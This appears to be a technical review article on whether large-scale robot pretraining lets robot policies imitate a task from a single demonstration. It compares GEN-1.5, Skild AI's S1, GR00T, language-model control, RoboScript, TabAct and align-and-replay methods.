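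Small specialized policies have also done well in competition. *How to Better Train VLAs* (2026) describes a robotics challenge in which the team Deeptouch.ai used π0.5 as its base model but switched to a small policy, trained from scratch, for picking up chemical bottles. That policy earned the only full score on an individual task in the on-site final.

These results cast some doubt on the 19% average that Generalist AI reports without pretraining. Its comparison used a network built like GEN-0, which may be too large to learn well from so little data. A small policy such as ACT might have scored higher on the same tasks, which would mean that pretraining contributed less than the comparison suggests.

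Still, a policy that can put one kind of ball into one basket can't replace a general model. Beyond one-shot imitation, pretraining also helps when demonstrations are scarce, and it can give a robot a starting point for learning by trial and error. Skild AI itself relies on this second use in *Physical Self-Play* (2026), where a simulated robot learns soccer by playing against recent versions of itself. The company says that models like S1 can't exceed human ability because they learn from human data, and that this later training can take them further. This is hard to reconcile with its suggestion that in-context learning may be the only purpose of pretraining.

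Huang and colleagues point out that better motor skill doesn't help a robot identify which of several possible procedures a person wants. Pretraining can shorten the demonstration it needs to a few seconds, but someone still has to give one.

### Does more pretraining always make adaptation cheaper?

Generalist AI says that every trend it measured was towards faster and cheaper adaptation. Pretraining doesn't guarantee this in other model families. Chand and Villa Floran (2026), in *How Many Demonstrations Does a VLA Need?*, fine-tuned six pretrained models on simulated tabletop tasks. On one set of ten tasks, five of the six reached success rates of 97% to 99% with all 432 demonstrations. With 50 demonstrations across the ten tasks, their success rates ranged from 31% to 94%.

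Four of the models came from successive versions of Nvidia's GR00T. Nvidia reports that each version is better than the last without fine-tuning, and the later ones had more pretraining data and larger action-generating parts. Yet the older N1.5 learned more from few demonstrations than N1.6 and N1.7 on three of the four sets of tasks. With 25 demonstrations, N1.5 succeeded in 36% to 47% of attempts, depending on the set, and the newer versions in 5% to 28%. The newer versions were slightly ahead only on long tasks.

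The pretraining recipe can matter more than the amount of data. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 has the same architecture as its predecessor, π0, and differs mainly in its pretraining, but it needed only one-half to one-fifth as many demonstrations to perform as well. Chand and Villa Floran caution that the models differ in many ways at once and that all their tests were in simulation. Still, the GR00T results mean that a developer can't assume a model that performs better without further training will also be easier to teach.

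Their experiments also suggest that a model adapts best through the parts that were trained during pretraining. GR00T's vision and language network is largely frozen in pretraining, and freezing it again during fine-tuning lowered the performance of the three newest versions by at most six percentage points. Physical Intelligence trains all parts of its models together, and freezing that network during fine-tuning lowered their performance by between 23 and 56 points with the full datasets on the two sets tested. By analogy, a model trained to use demonstrations in pretraining should be better at using them afterwards, which favors Skild AI's approach.

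### Train for the ability or wait for it?

Skild AI's comparison is the best argument for training a model to follow demonstrations. Two policies were trained on the same 100,000 hours of data, and the one trained with video prompts did seven times as well on unfamiliar tasks. The weaker policy was trained to follow instructions, so the comparison doesn't show whether paired training is better than Generalist AI's stream training. A third policy, trained on the same hours as continuous recordings and then given a demonstration, would complete the comparison.

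Waiting has some advantages. Continuous recordings need no matching, so a company can use nearly everything it collects. S1's lower score on familiar tasks after 1,000 hours suggests that paired training may also reduce performance when data is scarce. A small company with a fixed list of jobs might do better with written instructions.

But a developer who waits for the ability can't know whether it will appear or last. A compromise would be to pretrain on continuous recordings and then add a short stage of paired training, much as the RoboTTT researchers did with their circuits. If GEN-1.5 already has most of what it needs to use a demonstration, such a stage might raise its 59% with little extra training. Generalist AI hasn't said whether it has tried this.

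### Which data to collect

Prediction error alone is not enough to choose pretraining data for one-shot imitation. Generalist pretrained models on eight datasets from different suppliers. The datasets ranged from recordings of specific tasks to recordings of people doing anything they liked. After fine-tuning, the best and worst models differed by less than 5% in prediction error. Generalist also measured reverse KL divergence, which takes into account how varied the model's proposed actions are.

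The two measures gave conflicting results. One dataset, which combined free activity with the in-between kind, produced the highest error of the eight on tests of dexterity and practical applications, but the best score on the second measure for applications and generalization. The company concludes that quality and diversity matter more than volume, and that different mixtures suit different kinds of later training. It did not report testing whether any of these models could follow a demonstration given as input.

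The mixture of pretraining data could matter even more for in-context imitation. If the repeated-cycle hypothesis is right, recordings of specific tasks would supply repetition and recordings of free activity would supply variety, but the total number of hours doesn't measure how much the data has of either.

The two companies also disagree about data sources. Generalist AI relies on people wearing recording devices. Skild AI calls relying on a single source short-sighted and combines four: people steering robots, people using handheld grippers, video from head-mounted or similar cameras, and simulation. Recordings of robots are closest to what the policy will have to do but are the hardest to collect in quantity, while ordinary video is plentiful but furthest from the robot's task. Neither company has published a comparison showing which approach produces better one-shot imitation.

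Skild AI spends three dollars on quality control for every dollar it spends on collecting data, and screens its recordings for precision and coherence. Such screening may suit paired training, where the prompt already supplies the example. In stream training, strict screening could remove fumbles and second attempts, which Jim Fan thinks are among the most useful parts of human data. S1 retries failed steps although Skild AI collected no data for that purpose, so screening evidently doesn't have to eliminate this behavior, but it is unknown how much screening reduces it.

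### How far can developers forecast unplanned abilities?

Scaling laws let a developer forecast average prediction error, but a new ability may hardly affect that average. Suppose an earlier example helps at only 2% of the moments in a recording, and learning to use such examples halves the error at those moments. If the error was previously about the same at every moment, the average falls by 1%. That is much less than the difference between Generalist's best and worst datasets, so nobody looking at the overall curve would notice the change.

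Fine-tuning small models may help predict what larger ones will be able to do from a prompt. Snell, Wallace and colleagues, in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), found that language models show an ability at a smaller scale when fine-tuned on the task than when prompted. By fine-tuning small models on varying amounts of data, they could in some cases predict whether models trained with up to about four times the computing power would succeed from a prompt. GEN-1.5's history fits this pattern, since the number of gradient steps it needed had been falling before anyone tried giving it a demonstration without any gradient steps. But the models that Zhou and colleagues tested became easier to fine-tune while remaining poor at one-shot imitation, so easier fine-tuning does not reliably predict one-shot imitation.

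Testing every checkpoint of a model with physical prompts is safer than forecasting its abilities, but it can't reveal abilities that nobody has thought to test.

Unplanned abilities also affect safety. Generalist AI wrote of GEN-1 that improvised actions have physical consequences and can be a liability as well as a strength, because success includes avoiding actions the robot should not take. GEN-1.5 can sometimes copy a person's bare hands after watching them through the robot's cameras, so a colleague working in view of the robot might prompt it by accident. The company has not reported this happening, but a developer who doesn't know that a model can imitate what it sees has no reason to check for accidental prompting.

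### Have other large models picked it up?

A second model that developed the ability without specific training would be strong evidence for a threshold. No other robot model with 100,000 hours of data or more appears to have done so yet. Paxton names four groups that have scaled up in-context learning for robots: Generalist AI, Skild AI, Rhoda AI and Robbyant, a team at the Chinese company Ant Group. He treats their results together as proof that the approach scales. Skild AI's S1 has at least 100,000 hours of data, but the company built it to have this ability.

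Skild AI may already be able to check this. It trained its policy that takes written instructions on the same 100,000 hours of data as its policy that takes videos. If the instruction policy keeps enough of its own history, the company could insert a demonstration into that history and see whether it helps. If it does, that would suggest that one-shot imitation can arise at a fraction of Generalist AI's scale. A failure would be harder to interpret, because a policy trained with written instructions may have had little reason to learn from its history.

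Rhoda AI has far more video than either company has recordings. According to RoboPapers' *Ep#79*, it trains its base model on hundreds of years of web video, and a single century is about 877,000 hours. The company then adds robot data and can adapt the model to a complicated task with as little as 20 hours of recordings. Web video doesn't record the forces or joint movements behind an action, so an hour of it is not equivalent to an hour of Generalist AI's data. Rhoda AI has also shown a robot learning from a human video in its input, which suggests that much of what a model needs for one-shot imitation could come from data that no robot company had to collect.

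## Can robots learn from one demonstration without large-scale robot pretraining?

In several recent tests, robots learned from one demonstration without large-scale robot pretraining. The systems were pretrained mostly on text, images or tables of numbers. These results could weaken Generalist AI's case for collecting more robot data, but most of the evidence comes from simulators or slow work with rigid objects, and it does not yet extend to fast two-handed work.

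### A language model in direct control

The simplest alternative is to let a general-purpose language model that accepts images control the robot. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, tried this with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra without fine-tuning it for the robot. At each turn, the model received three camera views and the robot's position, then output where the grippers should go next. Ordinary planning software calculated the joint movements.

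On RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 22.5% of 2,100 attempts. The best of the 40 robot-trained policies on the public leaderboard averaged 19.3%, although those policies did not receive the written task descriptions that GPT-6 Astra had. GPT-6 Astra did well when a task depended on understanding an instruction and badly when it depended on precision. It arranged digits into the largest possible number in 60% of attempts, while no trained policy reached 5%. It built a tower in 2% of attempts, compared with 78.7% for the best trained policy.

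Zhang and colleagues then repeated 340 attempts across 34 tasks, adding to the model's input a demonstration of the same task with the objects in different positions. Average success fell when the demonstration was included.

Other groups got large gains by presenting the demonstration differently. In *Transferring the Intelligence of VLMs to Robotic Control*, Guo, Mo and colleagues (2026) rewrote the demonstration as commands the model itself could give, such as moving the left gripper a certain distance along one axis, and added a short reason for each step. One demonstration raised the success rate from 53.2% to 73.6% on RoboTwin, another set of simulated two-armed tasks, and from 35.7% to 47.2% on RoboDojo.

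Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboICL*, used the same format for the demonstration and the robot's own attempt: the scene before an action, the action, and the scene after it. On ten RoboDojo tasks, one demonstration raised GPT-6 Astra's average score for partial progress from 45.6 to 60.6 out of 100. The whole gain came from two tasks, building a tower, which rose from 16 to 100, and folding clothes, which rose from 4 to 84. The other eight scores fell by about two points on average. An average over many tasks can therefore hide a few where a demonstration helps greatly, though each task's score here comes from only about five attempts.

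The same system also controlled a real arm. Its average progress score on inserting a peg, folding a towel and building a small bridge rose from 14 with no demonstration to 63 with one and 79 with three. After three demonstrations, the robot scored 100 on the towel it had been shown but 40 on a larger one, perhaps because the model copied the demonstrated movement too closely.

Cheng, Yi and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a video of a person picking up a towel or a notebook (*In-Context Robot Learning with VLM Agents*, 2026). The robot succeeded in four of six attempts with the video and none of six without it. Attempts took between 16 and 25 minutes on average, and the robot's two arms repeatedly collided during the experiments.

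When the model looks at the demonstration also matters. In *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) let an agent (a language model that acts through software tools over many steps) look up short clips of a demonstration video as it worked. On ten long simulated tasks with the objects rearranged, this raised success from 72% to 84%, while putting the whole video into the input lowered it to 66%. In a sample of 100 lookups, 68 came after a step had gone wrong. The agent still used a pretrained robot policy to grasp things, so it is not a complete alternative to robot pretraining.

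### Practicing in a simulator

A demonstration recorded elsewhere cannot show a robot what will go wrong on its own table. Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation*, therefore had an agent practice each task in a simulator. Their system, RoboScript, leaves the language model's weights alone and stores what the agent learns in a text file, which the agent reads at every step. It works in four stages:

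1. The agent builds a library of movement skills from the demonstrations of all the tasks, writing new code for any movement that the existing skills can't reproduce.
2. It studies the one demonstration of a task and writes notes on the role of each object, the order of the steps and how to grip things, for example by the middle of a handle. A program rejects notes that contain fixed positions.
3. It practices in the demonstrated layout and then in new ones. After a failure in a new layout, it revises the notes and keeps the revision only if a retry succeeds.
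4. It stops revising and does the task in layouts it has not practiced.

With the strongest language model tested, practice took about 35 simulated attempts per task. RoboScript then succeeded in 83.4% of 1,000 attempts at 50 RoboTwin tasks. The best policy trained on 50 demonstrations of each task averaged 61.7%.

Nearly all of that gap comes from scenes with altered lighting, textures, table heights and clutter, where RoboScript succeeded 83.2% of the time and the trained policy 41.8%. Policies trained on altered scenes might have narrowed the gap, but Fang and colleagues left them out. On plain scenes, which are the fairer comparison, RoboScript with one demonstration plus practice did about as well as the policy trained on 50 demonstrations (83.6% versus 81.5%).

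The researchers also removed parts of the system and retested it on ten of the tasks. Given a written instruction but no demonstration or practice, the agent succeeded in 68% of attempts. Adding only the demonstration made no difference, as Zhang and colleagues also found, but adding practice as well raised success to 78.5%. In separate runs, the agent succeeded in 86% of attempts after practice with the demonstration and 56.5% after practice without it, so the improvement required both. Still, the language model and skill library were enough for most of the successes, and GEN-1.5's 59% has no baseline without a demonstration for comparison.

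Fang and colleagues then transferred the notes to a physical two-armed robot of a different type. It rang a bell in 10 of 10 attempts, picked up a roller with both arms in 7, moved a playing card in 7 and stacked two bowls in 6. The robot followed a sequence planned in advance, so these runs did not test whether it could recover from mistakes.

RoboScript's main drawback is that it needs a simulated version of each task, including a check for success. Cloth and cables are harder to simulate, and the researchers list them among the system's weak points, along with close cooperation between the arms. The system is also slow. A simulated attempt took a median of 6.4 minutes, and the robot spent about 80% of that time waiting for the language model. With a lighter model, the median fell to 3.6 minutes and average success was still 78.1%, so the waiting time may shrink as models improve.

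### A demonstration as a table of numbers

A tabular foundation model is a network that takes some complete rows of a table and predicts the missing values in a new row, with no change to its weights. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Surprisingly Effective In-Context Robot Learners*, Xu, Cai and colleagues (2026) used one pretrained without robot data.

TabAct turns each moment of a demonstration into a row in a table. The inputs are a compressed description of the camera images and the robot's position, and the outputs are the next eight actions. When the robot works, its current observation becomes a new row with the actions missing. The model fills them in, the robot carries them out, and the process repeats.

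Each action consists of six numbers for the gripper's motion and one for opening or closing it, so eight actions would require 56 outputs. The model predicts each output separately, so predicting many of them is slow. Xu and colleagues reduced the number of outputs to 26: six for the next movement, 12 that summarize the seven movements after it, and eight gripper commands.

With one demonstration, TabAct succeeded in 62.7% of attempts at nine unfamiliar LIBERO tasks and 49.3% at five from Meta-World, another simulated benchmark. With five demonstrations, it reached 81.3% and 84.5%. The pretrained robot model π0.5, fine-tuned on the same single demonstration, reached 41.7% and 25.2%. ICRT, which learns to follow demonstrations through paired training, scored 23.3% on LIBERO. But it trained on only seven tasks in each LIBERO set, so its score is weak evidence about large-scale paired training.

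Xu and colleagues also ran a test that Generalist AI has not published for GEN-1.5. They kept the starting scene the same and changed only the demonstration, which showed the robot opening a drawer, putting a bowl on a cabinet or putting it on a plate. TabAct completed the demonstrated task in 75.6% of attempts, and when it failed, it never completed a different task instead. A model can therefore learn to use a physical demonstration without training on any physical activity, just as models trained on DNA can learn from examples without training on language.

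The Meta-World test conditions were mild, however, because the objects stood exactly where they had in the demonstration and only the robot's starting position changed. TabAct has no memory of earlier observations, so it can't keep track of finished steps that leave no visible trace. It also needs about 0.9 seconds to predict eight actions. A simulator can be paused during that delay, but in the real world objects may move before the robot responds. Xu and colleagues have not yet tested TabAct on a physical robot.

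### Aligning the gripper and replaying the movement

Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day*, rely least on learning. They split a task into two stages, moving the gripper into position near an object and then interacting with the object, and record only the second.

For a new attempt, the robot picks the stored demonstration that best matches the task description and the object's shape and position. Using a depth camera, it estimates how the object has moved since the recording. If M is that movement, including any rotation, and G is the gripper's position and orientation at the start of the recording, the new starting point is

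G′ = MG.

If a jar has moved 20 centimeters to the right, for example, the gripper starts 20 centimeters further to the right. From there the robot replays the recorded movement without further correction.

Researchers recorded one demonstration of each of 1,000 tasks in 17 hours. A physical one-armed robot then succeeded in 78.25% of 2,000 attempts at these tasks, and in 68% of 200 attempts at 100 further tasks with unfamiliar objects.

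Most of GEN-1.5's ten tasks are also short interactions with one or two objects. One is unzipping a pencil pouch, which is very close to unzipping a handbag, one of the examples Dreczkowski and colleagues give. Aligning the gripper with the pouch and then replaying the demonstration might therefore work fairly well. Without a comparison to this kind of replay, GEN-1.5's success rate doesn't show that its test tasks require a large pretrained model.

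A replay can't react to what happens during the interaction, so the method often failed at folding fabric and at insertions that required millimeter accuracy. It could also overlook a small feature such as a kettle's spout and approach the kettle from the wrong side. The researchers tested it with one arm and one interaction at a time.

Their controlled experiments also offer some support for scaling. With three demonstrations per task, align-and-replay did better than a single trained policy with 50. But the trained policy improved quickly between 10 and 50 demonstrations and benefited from a greater variety of tasks, while methods that split the task were leveling off. Dreczkowski and colleagues expect the single policy to do better once data is plentiful.

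### Requirements, speed and tests

| System | What a new task requires | Computing time | One-shot tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEN-1.5 | A recording of 3 to 12 seconds | Not published | Physical, two arms |
| RoboICL, by Liu and colleagues | A robot demonstration and a written task description | About 38 to 53 minutes per simulated attempt, including the simulator | Simulated, plus three physical tasks with one arm |
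| RoboScript, by Fang and colleagues | A demonstration, a simulated version of the task and calibrated depth cameras | Median of 6.4 minutes per simulated attempt | Simulated, plus four physical tasks with two arms |
| TabAct, by Xu and colleagues | A robot demonstration | 0.9 seconds per eight actions | Simulated only |
| Align-and-replay, by Dreczkowski and colleagues | A demonstration of the interaction and a calibrated depth camera | No model calls during the interaction | Physical, one arm |

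The success rates of these systems can't be ranked, because each comes from a different set of tasks. For example, π0.5 succeeded in 70.7% of attempts on RoboTwin's plain scenes, 46.0% on its altered scenes and 6.9% on RoboDojo. GEN-1.5's 59% success rate could be much higher or lower on any of these benchmarks.

### What robot pretraining appears to add

Large-scale robot pretraining does not seem necessary for working out which task a demonstration shows, or for adapting a short movement to an object in a new place. General language models, a tabular model and a geometric calculation can each do some of this. It also seems unnecessary for slow work with rigid objects, at least when the robot can practice in a simulator or wait minutes for a language model's output.

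Its clearest advantage is in quick reactions to contact and movement. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Astra never inserted tubes into a rack, while the best trained policy succeeded in 59.3% of attempts. GPT-6 Astra also missed a moving object on a conveyor in one recorded attempt. *Atomic Policy* (2026) compares direct control by the same model with a system that combines a language model with trained skills. Direct control was better at pushing blocks around a flat surface, with 98.0% success against 86.3%. The system with trained skills did better on tasks that required precise grasps and good timing, with 60.0% success against 52.0%, though with 50 test episodes that gap could be chance.

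Precision alone may not require robot pretraining. With one demonstration, RoboICL scored 78 out of 100 at putting a coin into a narrow slot, while no robot-trained policy in the comparison scored above 19. It used a camera on the robot's wrist to make a series of tiny corrections, pausing for the language model each time. This works for a coin that the gripper holds still, but not for an object that slips or swings during the pause.

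None of the alternatives to large-scale robot pretraining has shown fast, closely coordinated two-handed work. Pretraining likely has an advantage here, but it is unmeasured because Generalist AI has not published a one-shot success rate for such work. The best evidence of an advantage is GEN-1's box folding, which required fine-tuning on the task as well as pretraining.

The two approaches can also work together. Bao and colleagues' agent calls on a trained policy that, on its own, succeeded in 50% of attempts on LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark of altered tabletop tasks. Success rose to 92.6% when a GPT-6 Astra agent decided when to use the policy, and to 96.5% when the agent also had access to the demonstration clips. In a system like this, a general model interprets the demonstration and robot training provides the ability to grasp. Skild AI suggests nearly the opposite, that in-context learning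 may be the only purpose of robot pretraining.
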